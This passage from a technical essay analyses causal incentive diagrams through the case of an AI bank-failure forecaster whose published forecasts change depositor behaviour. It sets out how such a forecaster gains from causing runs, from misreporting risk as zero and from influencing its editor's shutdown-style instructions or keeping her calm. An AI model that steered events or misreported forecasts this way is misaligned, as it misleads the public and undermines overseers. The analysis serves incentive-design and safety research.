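For the weak bank, this is (1 − 1.9) × (0.3 − 0.95), or 0.585. The formula gives zero for every d if readers' reactions never change the probability of the event. It also gives zero if p is 0.5, because a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

That exception applies to the simplified Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, in which any forecast above 0.5 leads policymakers to prevent the infections. Under squared error, the best available forecast is exactly 0.5. Policymakers then do nothing, many people are infected, and the error is 0.25. If we keep this forecast but let policymakers react as if it had been 0.9, they prevent the infections, and the error is still 0.25. So the outcome has no instrumental control incentive, even though the forecast completely determines it. The outcome still has a value of control of 0.25, because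 a forecaster that could set infections directly would reduce its error to zero.

A variable can also have an instrumental control incentive but no value of control. This is true of the depositors' action A if every bank is weak. The optimal forecast already makes every depositor withdraw, so the forecaster would gain nothing from controlling them directly. Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This is true of the graphs, since any diagram that admits the incentive on a variable also admits value of control for it, but in a particular model a variable can have either one without the other.

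### How the choice of diagram affects the result

A forecaster may also gain from changing readers' trust, T. In the earlier example, where half the readers trusted the newspaper and the forecaster saw the survey, the expected error for weak banks was about 0.129. If everyone trusted the newspaper, the error would fall to 0.0475, so controlling trust would be worth about 0.081. But no arrow leads from the forecast to trust, so the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on T.

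This depends on the diagram covering only one forecast. If the newspaper publishes every week, this week's forecast may affect how much people trust next week's. When the designers train the system on its total score, a path runs from this week's forecast through next week's trust and withdrawals to the total. Carey shows that the single-decision test can still rule out incentives in such cases if we treat all other decisions as ordinary variables. The test doesn't rule out an incentive here, because the new path passes through trust.

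Carey and colleagues also warn that finding no incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose the newspaper scores its forecasts against the bank's share price on the day of publication instead of whether the bank eventually fails. The failure comes too late to affect the score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. But a forecast that scores well by frightening depositors and pushing down the price may still bring down the bank. Carey's thesis extends the test to sets of variables, so an analyst could test the price and the failure together. There is an instrumental control incentive on a set if the path passes through any variable in it.

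Whether the diagram shows a control incentive also depends on what it treats as the system's utility. Carey discusses an example from Paul Christiano of a learning system that picks the action with the highest estimated reward. If the utility node is the real reward, the future state of the world lies on a path from the action to the utility and may have an instrumental control incentive. If the utility node is the system's estimate, which it calculates from the present state and the action, the future state is only a side effect and has no such incentive, even though the system behaves the same way in both cases.

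A forecaster could also work like this, by estimating the score of each possible forecast from the bank's accounts and announcing the best one. A diagram that ends at the estimated score has no path through the bank. But if the system learned its estimates from published forecasts, it will have learned that high forecasts for weak banks score well, which they do because depositors react to them. Carey leaves open how to choose between a diagram with the estimated score and one with the real score. The real score is the more cautious choice for a forecaster with a history of published forecasts, because the diagram then includes the depositors' reactions that shaped the forecaster's estimates.

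## Which of these incentives are wanted in a forecaster, and can they be separated?

The graphical tests identify possible incentives, but the people who build and use a forecaster have to decide which ones they want. The table below classifies the incentives in the published-forecast diagram, with two variables added. These are readers' trust, T, which the forecaster observes through a survey, and a sensitive attribute, Z, which here is the ethnicity of a bank's owners. If lenders charge more to banks whose owners belong to an ethnic minority, Z affects the bank's health and so its accounts, although the forecaster never observes Z directly.

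| Variable | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the bank's health | admitted | admitted | ruled out | Response wanted: a good forecast has to track the bank's health |
| E, the accounts | admitted | admitted | ruled out | Response wanted: the accounts are the forecaster's evidence about the bank |
| Z, the owner's ethnicity | admitted | admitted | ruled out | Response often unwanted, even if it improves accuracy, because it may be discriminatory |
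| T, readers' trust | admitted | admitted | ruled out for a single forecast | Response disputed: it can keep a published forecast correct or help the forecaster to move readers |
| A, readers' action | ruled out | admitted | admitted | Control unwanted: the forecaster should not cause withdrawals to improve its score |
| Y, whether the bank fails | ruled out | admitted | admitted | Control unwanted: the forecast should report the risk, not add to it |

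Every variable in the table admits value of control, so this column doesn't help to separate good incentives from bad ones, but it does show where an error in the diagram would matter. Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that real systems can have influence that their designers left out of the model. For example, a 2014 demonstration showed that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code. A game-playing system could in principle use this to change its own reward. If a forecaster would gain from controlling a variable, its designers should check carefully that it can't.

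The last two rows concern why the forecaster chooses a number, but designers may be happy for the number to affect people. A flood warning is useful because people leave their homes. Carey uses the separate term "impact incentive" when every optimal policy shifts a variable away from its value under some baseline policy, whether or not the shift improves the score. A diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable whenever the variable and the score are both downstream of the decision, even on separate paths. So if all the newspaper's readers live abroad and can't affect the bank, the diagram still admits an impact incentive on what they do, but no instrumental control incentive.

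### Responses that may be unfair

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grade. Gender affects none of these.

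The high school is therefore a requisite observation, but gender is not. The minimal reduction keeps the path from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race even though race is not an input to the model. It does not admit one on gender, which is an input.

Whether this response is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Kusner and colleagues proposed one called counterfactual fairness in 2017. For a forecaster, it requires that

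P(F_a′ = p | e, a) = P(F = p | e, a)

for every possible forecast p, where e is what the forecaster observed about the applicant, a is the applicant's actual race and a′ is any other race. To check this, we take a particular applicant, work out which school they would have attended if their race had been different, and apply the same policy to that school. The policy is fair if each prediction is as probable as before.

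Everitt and colleagues prove that an attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. The easy direction is that without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its prediction when the attribute changes, so that policy is counterfactually fair.

For the other direction, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It might still respond to race in individual cases, for example by choosing at random between equally good predictions in a way that depends on the school. But fairness means that changing an applicant's race can't change which predictions have a positive probability, so we can list all predictions in a fixed order and always choose the first one that has a positive probability under the original policy. The new policy is also optimal and doesn't respond to race, so race has no response incentive.

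This conclusion is stronger than the arrows into the prediction alone can support. Kusner and colleagues showed that a policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if that attribute is upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream here, so a badly trained model could be unfair with respect to either. The theorem also implies that training for accuracy can reward unfairness with respect to race but not gender.

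Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the model, which removes the response incentive on race. In their small example, this leaves gender as the only observation. Gender carries no information about grades, so the model can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. The model would also gain more than before from learning an applicant's race, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might infer race from an unexpected correlation with something it still observes.

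Carey and colleagues discuss the objection that the original model was acceptable, using a model that predicts car accidents from drivers' addresses and marital status. Race affects where people live, and where they live affects how many accidents are recorded. One could argue that address is reasonable to use, so the effect of race through address is harmless. Carey and colleagues suggest a combined test, under which a model has an incentive to be unfair only if an attribute such as race has both a response incentive and value of information. Under this test, the accident model has no incentive to be unfair, because it already knows the address and so race has no value of information.

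The grade predictor would also pass, because race has no value of information there either. But if race has a response incentive, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. The two tests give different results because they are based on different views about whether a university may penalise applicants for the school they attended, and further analysis of the diagram won't settle that question.

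### Responses that are required

A system that people may need to switch off has to respond to a shutdown instruction, which Carey calls obedience. In his model of shutdown, a system is guaranteed not to harm its human overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

Suppose the newspaper's editor can tell the system to withhold a forecast when she is worried about causing a run. We add her instruction, I, to the diagram with an arrow I→F. If the score depends only on accuracy and the editor knows nothing about the bank beyond its accounts, the instruction is nonrequisite, so an optimal forecaster can ignore it.

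Now suppose the editor gives the instruction because she has heard privately that the bank is in trouble. Her instruction is then evidence about the bank, so it is requisite and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. But the system would improve its accuracy by publishing a higher forecast, the opposite of what she asked for. Everitt and colleagues' *Incentives from a causal perspective* acknowledges that a graph can show whether a system has an incentive to respond, but not whether it will respond appropriately.

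To make obedience optimal, the designers have to add an arrow I→S and score the system on whether it follows the instruction. They could assign an error of 0 for withholding a forecast when told to, and an error of 1 for publishing one anyway or for withholding one without being told. An optimal forecaster would then obey, but it would also get a perfect score whenever the editor intervened, so it would gain from more interventions.

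The system can't influence the instruction for the current forecast, because that instruction arrives before the system chooses. But, as with readers' trust, a weekly forecaster trained on its total score could affect later instructions. An alarming forecast this week might make the editor more likely to intervene next week. If the designers penalised withheld forecasts instead, the system would gain from keeping the editor calm. The designers want the instruction to affect the forecast without the forecast affecting later instructions, so they have to consider the two paths separately.

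### Removing one incentive and keeping the other

A control incentive depends only on the paths out of the forecast. For a response incentive, there must be a path that carries information into the forecast, and the information must be useful, which can also depend on the paths out. Removing control incentives can therefore remove some response incentives, but not the other way around.

Suppose the designers hide the accounts from the published forecaster to try to make it safer. This deletes E→F and with it the response incentive on the bank's health. But the path F→A→Y→S remains, and so does the instrumental control incentive on the bank's failure.

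Hiding the accounts can even make matters worse. Suppose four banks in five are weak and all depositors trust the newspaper. As before, a weak bank fails with probability 0.95 after a run and 0.3 otherwise, while a strong bank fails with probability 0.2 after a run and 0.1 otherwise. A forecaster that sees the accounts scores best by announcing 0.95 for weak banks and 0.1 for strong ones, so only the weak banks suffer runs.

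Without the accounts, it has to choose one forecast for all of them:

| | Average probability of failure | Lowest expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast below 0.5, no runs | 0.26 | 0.192 |
| Forecast of 0.5 or more, runs on every bank | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The optimal forecast is therefore 0.8 for every bank. The forecaster no longer responds to a bank's health, but it now causes runs on strong banks too and doubles their probability of failure.

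Hiding one observation can also make a system respond to another. In the fitness example from 2019, the estimate of walking distance was useless because the system already had the step count it was based on. If the designers hid the step count, the estimate would become useful. Similarly, a forecaster that can't see a bank's accounts may start to rely on newspaper articles about them.

Cutting F→A works much better because the forecast can then no longer affect the outcome, as in the fixed-outcome diagram. The forecaster loses its instrumental control incentives on the depositors' action and the bank's failure, but keeps its incentive to respond to the bank's health, the incentive its designers wanted most.

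Cutting this arrow can't create new responses either. The forecaster has the same observations as before, and deleting an arrow elsewhere in the graph can't open a path between any of them and the score, so nonrequisite observations stay nonrequisite.

The response to readers' trust should also disappear, but this requires deleting a second arrow. If we delete only F→A, the survey is still requisite because trust still affects withdrawals, which affect the bank (T→A→Y). But in the bank example, trust matters only because it determines how depositors react to the forecast. Once they have no forecast to react to, T→A no longer represents anything, so we should delete it as well. The survey then becomes nonrequisite.

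If trusting readers also act on the newspaper's ordinary reporting about banks, T→A has to stay. The forecaster would then have a good reason to use the survey, because it would help predict withdrawals that the forecast didn't cause.

The main drawback of cutting F→A is that the resulting forecast takes no account of what would happen if somebody published it.

### Predicting readers' reactions or exploiting them

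When the forecast has to be public, it is harder to say whether the forecaster should respond to trust. Compare the weak bank with a failing bank, which has a 0.6 probability of failure without a run and 0.95 with one. Trusting and distrustful depositors react to forecasts as before. The optimal forecasts are:

| | Readers distrust the newspaper | Readers trust the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | 0.3 | 0.95 |
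| Failing bank | 0.6 | 0.95 |

To forecast the failing bank correctly, a forecaster has to know whether readers trust it. If it announced 0.6 to trusting readers, they would withdraw their money and the forecast would be much too low. Only 0.95 would still be correct after they read it. For the weak bank, 0.3 would also be correct, and the forecaster chooses 0.95 only because that forecast has a lower expected error.

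Most people would accept the first use of the survey and object to the second. But the two banks have the same diagram, with the same response incentive on trust and the same instrumental control incentive on failure, and removing the survey affects both uses. As calculated earlier, removing the survey prevents the run on the weak bank if half the readers trust the newspaper. For the failing bank, the forecaster would then announce 0.775 to everyone, which is too low if they trust it and too high if they don't, and the trusting readers would still run.

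The incentives are easier to separate in a similar case from university admissions. Berkeley once admitted a higher proportion of men than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues (2019) compare two universities that both use an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill the right number of places in each department, while the other wants to admit fewer women and uses the department as a proxy for gender. The path from gender to admission is the same, but the second university may have an incentive to infer gender and the first does not. The diagrams can show this difference because the universities have different objectives, whereas the forecaster has the same objective for both banks, to minimise squared error.

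The forecaster's intentions don't separate the two cases either. Under an existing definition that Carey describes, a forecaster intends to affect a variable if a rejected policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one had the chosen policy's effect on that variable been guaranteed. If a run on the weak bank were guaranteed, announcing 0.3 would give an expected error of 0.47, compared with 0.0475 for announcing 0.95, so by this definition the forecaster did not intend to affect whether the bank failed.

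By Carey's second definition, a forecaster intends to affect a variable if the chosen policy would have done no better than the rejected one without its effect on that variable. Without the run, a forecast of 0.95 would have an error of 0.6325, which is worse than the 0.21 for announcing 0.3, so the forecaster intended the run by this definition. For the failing bank, if we compare 0.95 with a forecast of 0.49 that avoids a run, the forecaster again intends the run under the second definition but not the first.

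The weak bank has two forecasts that would be correct once announced, and the other bank has only one. To let the forecaster anticipate its readers without exploiting them, the designers would need a rule for choosing between correct forecasts. Squared error is already such a rule, and for the weak bank it favours the forecast of a run.

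## Does the incentive mean that an optimal forecaster would steer events?

An instrumental control incentive on the outcome means that the forecast affects its own score by changing what happens. It is tempting to conclude that an optimal forecaster will try to bring about a particular outcome, but this runs together four different claims:

- The graph admits the incentive, so at least one choice of numbers produces it.
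- The actual model, with its own numbers and scoring rule, has the incentive.
- The forecaster can score better by making one outcome more likely than another.
- The forecaster intends that outcome, meaning that it chooses its forecast in order to bring the outcome about.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. In the Covid-19 example, the graph admits an incentive that the model doesn't have. Two other ways that readers could react to a forecast show that one of the remaining claims can hold without the next. Both reactions fit the published-forecast diagram, so its arrows aren't enough to tell them apart.

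### Two forecasts with the same score

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.1 after any forecast below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 after any forecast of 0.5 or more. A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct once announced, so that f(p) = p. This bank has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9.

With f(p) in place of the fixed probability q, the formula for the expected squared error becomes

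L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. The second is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is correct. Here the second term is 0.09 whatever the newspaper prints, so the forecaster can only improve its score by reducing the first term. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both reduce it to zero, so both are optimal.

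Every optimal policy still has an instrumental control incentive on the bank's failure, including a policy of tossing a coin between the two forecasts. If the scorer receives 0.1 but depositors react as if they had read 0.9, the expected error rises from 0.09 to 0.73. The same happens if the two forecasts are swapped.

Yet the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either world. The choice matters a great deal to the bank, but it depends on something other than the score, such as how the software breaks ties.

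Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe a similar case in which people trust a system's stock market forecasts so much that prices move as it predicts. They worry that a system which considers the effects of its forecasts will choose the self-consistent forecast that leaves the least uncertainty. For the bank, both forecasts leave the same uncertainty, but only because the numbers are symmetrical. If the higher probability of failure were 0.91 instead of 0.9, the expected error of the higher forecast would be 0.0819, and 0.91 would be the only optimal forecast. The forecaster would then make the bank about nine times as likely to fail to reduce its own expected error by less than 0.01.

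This small change hardly affects the result of the incentive test, raising the gap between the two expected scores from 0.64 to about 0.66. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to whether the forecaster would steer, since it can be large when the forecaster has nothing to gain from steering.

### A false forecast with the best score

Now suppose that depositors react gradually, and the probability of failure is

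f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

Each increase of 10 percentage points in the forecast makes failure 4 points more likely. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.4p gives a single self-consistent forecast, 1/3. An honest forecaster that understood how its readers respond would announce 1/3, and the probability of failure would then be 1/3.

To find the forecast with the best score, we write out the expected squared error:

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

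= f(p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= (0.2 + 0.4p)(1 − 2p) + p²

= 0.2 + 0.2p²

This is smallest when p is 0. The optimal forecaster announces that the bank cannot fail, although the bank then fails one time in five.

| Forecast | Probability of failure once announced | Squared distance from the truth | Remaining uncertainty | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 | 0.208 |
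| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

By announcing 0 instead of 1/3, the forecaster loses 0.04 in accuracy but removes 0.062 of uncertainty, because a calmer public makes the bank's survival easier to predict. The true probability of failure after a forecast of 0 is 0.2, but the forecaster can't recover the lost accuracy and keep the lower uncertainty by announcing 0.2, because depositors who read that forecast make failure more likely again.

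Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but here it rewards a false report, because the report changes the probability it is supposed to match.

The slope of the expected error shows where the reward for a false report comes from:

L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p)

The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second is the change in error from moving the outcome, which is the earlier incentive test applied to a very small change in what depositors read. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, so the forecaster can gain by moving away from that forecast unless it is exactly 0.5 or a small change in it has no effect on readers. At 1/3 the slope is about 0.13, so a lower forecast scores better. The bank with two optimal forecasts avoids this problem because its depositors react only when the forecast crosses 0.5, which makes f flat around both 0.1 and 0.9.

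Steering can also mean exaggerating the risk, when a higher forecast makes failure less likely. Suppose the bank's managers raise more capital when the forecast is bad, so that f(p) = 0.4 − 0.4p. The self-consistent forecast is about 0.286, but the best-scoring forecast is 0.333, which lowers the bank's probability of failure to 0.267.

### How often, and by how much, are the best-scoring forecasts false?

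Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies predictions that affect outcomes. It calls a best-scoring prediction "performatively optimal" and a self-consistent one "performatively stable". In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that in general neither property implies the other. They say the optimal prediction is usually more desirable because it has the lowest expected loss. That makes sense if the loss measures something we want to reduce for its own sake, but it is a poor reason to prefer a forecast of 0 to a forecast of 1/3 when readers want to know how likely the bank is to fail.

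Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function whose only self-consistent forecast is that probability, but for which some other forecast scores better. They start from an imaginary world in which every forecast fulfils itself. Some forecasts must score better than others there, because a strictly proper rule can't give the same expected score to every correct forecast. They then pull all the reactions slightly towards the chosen probability. This leaves only that probability as a self-consistent forecast, but if the pull is weak enough, a forecast that scored better in the original world still does. The gradual bank reaction has this form, since it pulls every forecast 60 per cent of the way towards 1/3.

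The next theorem concerns how common such cases are. If we draw a smooth reaction function at random from a suitably broad distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and optimal. This is because, by the slope formula, a forecast can be both only if the steering term happens to be zero at exactly that forecast. The theorem assumes that reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. Officials who act only when a forecast passes a fixed threshold don't react this way, so an optimal forecast may well be self-consistent in their case.

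The inaccuracy has a limit. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, setting the slope to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

Since p is never more than ½ away from ½, the forecast can't differ from the true probability by more than half the steepest slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this bound that also covers optimal forecasts of 0 or 1, other scoring rules and more than two outcomes. When the steepest slope, k, is less than 1, they also bound the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the self-consistent one. For a yes-or-no event under squared error, that distance is at most k/(2(1 − k)).

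With a slope of 0.4, these bounds are 0.2 and 1/3. The gradual bank reaction reaches both, so it is a worst case for readers with this much influence. In simulations of yes-or-no forecasts with straight-line reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the worst cases match the bounds for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes, the inaccuracy falls because the world follows the forecast so closely that almost any forecast is nearly true.

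They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear reactions, and 948 of the runs finished in time. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast. The general bounds were much too pessimistic here. The errors depended more strongly, but less reliably, on where the self-consistent forecast lay than on how strong the forecaster's influence was.

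These simulations show that substantial errors can occur without a carefully chosen example, but the reactions were generated at random rather than from data about readers. The size of the errors for a real newspaper would depend on how strongly its forecasts affect events, and most forecasts probably affect them very little.

### Accuracy without neutrality

Oesterheld and colleagues also ask whether a different scoring rule would make the optimal forecast accurate. When there are two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the optimal forecast as close to accurate as we like, provided we know a limit on how sharply readers' reactions change with the forecast. Their rule makes the penalty for a mistake grow exponentially with the probability of the event.

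In a simple version applied to the gradual bank reaction, the penalty for a given mistake is proportional to e^(Kp), where a larger K means steeper growth. The best forecast then exceeds the true probability by 0.4/K. If K is 10, the best forecast is 0.4 and the bank fails with probability 0.36. If K is 40, the best forecast is 0.35 and the bank fails with probability 0.34.

However, this rule slightly rewards the forecaster for making failure more likely than it would be after the self-consistent forecast, whereas squared error rewarded it for making failure less likely. The outcome the score favours therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the readers.

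The exponential rule is also hard to use. With K at 40, a mistake near a probability of 0.75 is penalized about 485 million times as heavily as the same mistake near 0.25. A system trained on this score could become very inaccurate at low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For three or more outcomes, no rule can give such a guarantee. When the forecaster's influence is small, the lowest limit on error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

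Even a rule that made every optimal forecast nearly true wouldn't make the forecaster neutral. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the exponential rule favours either the highest or the lowest of them. The forecaster can therefore steer events towards a bad outcome and still forecast it accurately.

### Does the forecaster intend the outcome?

People often distinguish what somebody wanted from what they merely knew would happen. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) requires that a logic of intention not treat every foreseen side effect as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition that applies to causal influence diagrams.

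Their basic test is close to the first of the two definitions Carey describes. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under that action. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still have a reason to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

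The full definition lets the test guarantee several outcomes together, because an agent may act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. The test can also guarantee an outcome under only some random circumstances, because an agent doesn't intend what would have happened by luck. In both cases, the definition uses only the smallest sets that make the alternative good enough, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

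Ward and colleagues prove that this kind of intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) had already interpreted training that removes the incentive to control a variable as producing an agent that doesn't intend to use it. Neither the incentive nor the intention is possible in the fixed-outcome diagram.

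Once the path exists, incentive and intention can differ. An incentive to control a variable is present if changing that variable, in either direction, would affect the expected score, whereas intention concerns a particular outcome. Ward and colleagues imagine a robotic surgeon that attempts a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. If the patient dies in surgery, the operation caused the death, but the robot intended only survival. Both definitions exclude effects with no path to the utility, such as extra newspaper sales, but only the definition of intention also excludes unwanted values of a variable that affects the utility.

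In the gradual bank reaction, the optimal forecast is 0 and the honest forecast is 1/3. To compare them, we can let a random whole number from 1 to 300 determine whether the bank fails. It fails on the first 60 numbers after a forecast of 0 and on the first 100 after a forecast of 1/3, so the false forecast of 0 saves it on 40 numbers. If the bank were guaranteed to survive on any 20 of those 40, announcing 1/3 would have an expected error of 0.20, the same as announcing 0. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the forecaster therefore intentionally causes the bank to survive on each of the 40 numbers.

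The other cases come out differently:

| Bank | Incentive on failure? | Does the score favour an outcome? | Does the forecaster intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with probability 0.1 or 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| Weak bank with trusting depositors (0.3 or 0.95) | Yes | Yes, failure | No |
| Fails with probability 0.2 + 0.4p | Yes | Yes, survival | Yes, in some circumstances |

The first bank's forecaster intends neither outcome, because the rejected forecast is already as good as the chosen one without either outcome being guaranteed. The weak bank is more troubling because its forecaster causes a run and scores much better as a result. As with Carey's first definition, however, this forecaster doesn't count as intending the failure, because guaranteeing the failure would make the rejected forecast of 0.3 score worse.

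This answer seems wrong, for a reason specific to forecasting. Bob wants the insurance money whatever else he does, but the forecaster benefits from the bank's failure only if it has also forecast failure. A test that guarantees the failure while leaving the rejected forecast at 0.3 can't detect this. Lawyers have a broader category, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intended. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave it out, but it would fit the case of the weak bank better.

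Their definition also depends on what the agent believes. If a forecaster's model of the world doesn't include readers, it can't intend to influence them, even if its forecasts do. Since we can rarely inspect that model, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which we fix the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They show that the test agrees with the definition if the system adapts optimally to every intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

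They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help, but once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help. Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user claimed to know them already. On a naive reading, this means that it had intended to teach the user, but the claim may simply have revealed what the text was about. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) has since used the definition to build benchmarks for consistent intentions in language models.

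When the behavioural test fixes the probability of failure, a forecaster scored by squared error does best to announce that probability. A forecaster that had announced 0 for the gradual bank would switch to 0.2. The weak bank's forecaster would still announce 0.95, because that was already the true probability. The test can therefore detect a forecaster that misreports to change events, but not one that causes a disaster and predicts it correctly.

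### Influence without an incentive

The presence of an incentive may not show that a forecaster will steer events. Armstrong and Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that its absence can also be much less reassuring than it looks.

Their target is a proposal by Carey and colleagues for a system that recommends social media posts. A system rewarded for clicks may get more of them by changing users' opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks it would have received if users' opinions had stayed the same. The influenced opinions then have no path to the reward in the diagram, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them.

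Armstrong and Gorman test this idea on a game that chooses opponents for its players and earns money when they buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys one. The designers try to remove the incentive by predicting purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed. But the same match teaches the player how to use a mace. The new ranking and the new skill always appear together in the data, so the system can't learn from the data which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes purchases to the skill, resetting the ranking doesn't change its predictions, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces.

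The same thing could happen to the weak bank's forecaster. Suppose an alarming forecast both triggers withdrawals and lowers the bank's share price, and the designers score forecasts against an estimate of whether the bank would have failed without the withdrawals. They have records of banks with both a run and a price fall, 95 per cent of which failed, and of banks with neither, 30 per cent of which failed. They have no records of banks with a price fall but no run, which is the case they need to estimate. An estimator that attributes failure to the run will give 0.3 for this case, and the forecaster will score best by announcing 0.3. But an estimator that attributes failure to the price fall will fit the records equally well and give 0.95, so the forecaster will still score best by announcing 0.95 and causing the run.

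In a reply below the post, the framework's developers agreed that a system may influence a variable it has no incentive to control, as a side effect of pursuing its real objective. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name partly for this reason. Armstrong and Gorman responded that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

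The objection does not refute the theorem, as another commenter pointed out. If we add the share price to the diagram of the bank example, a path runs from the forecast through the price to the estimated outcome and the score, so the diagram admits an incentive on the price. The mistake is to infer from "no incentive on withdrawals" that the forecaster has no reason to cause a run. Carey and colleagues had already warned about such proxies, but Armstrong and Gorman show that the usual way of removing an incentive tends to encounter them, because a single decision often changes several things at once.

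Better data can help when the two effects can be separated. If a regulator sometimes froze deposits after an alarming forecast, the records would include banks whose share price fell without a run, and the designers could see which estimator was right. But in the game, it is hard to show a player how to use a mace without also changing what the player thinks of maces. Armstrong and Gorman add that the few people who provide the missing combination may be unusual, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. A system that relied on such people to predict everyone else's purchases could behave very strangely.

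## Which ways of collecting and scoring forecasts create the incentive?

A forecaster's designers can rarely change how people react to it, but they choose when to publish each forecast, where the correct answer comes from and which errors to add together. These choices determine whether there is a causal path from the forecast, through its effects on the world, to the score.

### Correct answers that don't depend on the forecast

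Ordinary supervised learning fits the fixed-outcome diagram, because the correct answers don't depend on the system's answers. Everitt and colleagues point out in their catalogue of safety frameworks that theorem proving has the same structure. A program can check a proposed proof, and readers' reactions to the proof don't affect whether it is valid.

People can also supply the correct answers. In iterated distillation and amplification, weaker systems answer simpler questions, and a person combines their answers to answer a harder one. The designers then train a stronger system to give the same answer. The person uses the weaker systems' answers, not the stronger system's, so no path runs from the stronger system's answer through the person to the score.

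The incentive also depends on who records the outcome. Suppose a troubled bank merges with a rival, and an official who has read the newspaper's forecast has to rule on whether the merger counts as a failure. The merger is already over, but the forecast may still affect the ruling, which creates the path F→ruling→S. To block this path, the newspaper would have to withhold the forecast until after the ruling.

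### Forecasts published before the outcome is settled

If readers see the forecast before the outcome is settled, the published-forecast diagram applies, with its path F→A→Y→S. The stock-price forecasts discussed earlier are an example.

Forecasting only the near future can weaken the path from forecast to outcome, because readers need time to affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who chose short horizons because they expected new public health measures to have little effect within them. Short horizons wouldn't help much with banks, since a run can make a bank fail within days.

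Some forecasts are meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. Suppose a patient will fall ill with probability 0.8 if untreated and 0.1 if treated, and doctors treat anyone with a forecast of at least 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 leads to treatment and has an expected squared error of 0.58, because the patient will probably stay well. A forecast of 0.5 also leads to treatment, with an expected error of 0.25. A forecast just below 0.5 leaves the patient untreated and scores almost the same. The score therefore penalises a clear warning that leads to effective treatment, and gives the forecaster almost no reason to care whether the patient is treated.

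### Several forecasts in one score

A forecaster can also gain by influencing an event other than the one it is predicting. Suppose the newspaper's system first forecasts whether the central bank will raise interest rates, then whether a certain commercial bank will fail. The central bank ignores the forecast and raises rates with probability 0.4. If the interest-rate forecast is at least 0.6, depositors withdraw their money, which raises the commercial bank's probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.9. Before the system forecasts whether the commercial bank will fail, it sees whether depositors have withdrawn their money. The newspaper keeps this second forecast secret.

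Neither forecast affects the event it predicts, so each looks safe in a diagram that shows only that forecast, its outcome and its error. But the designers might train the system on the sum of the two errors.

| Interest-rate forecast | Expected error on interest rates | Probability that the bank fails | Expected error on the bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
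| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

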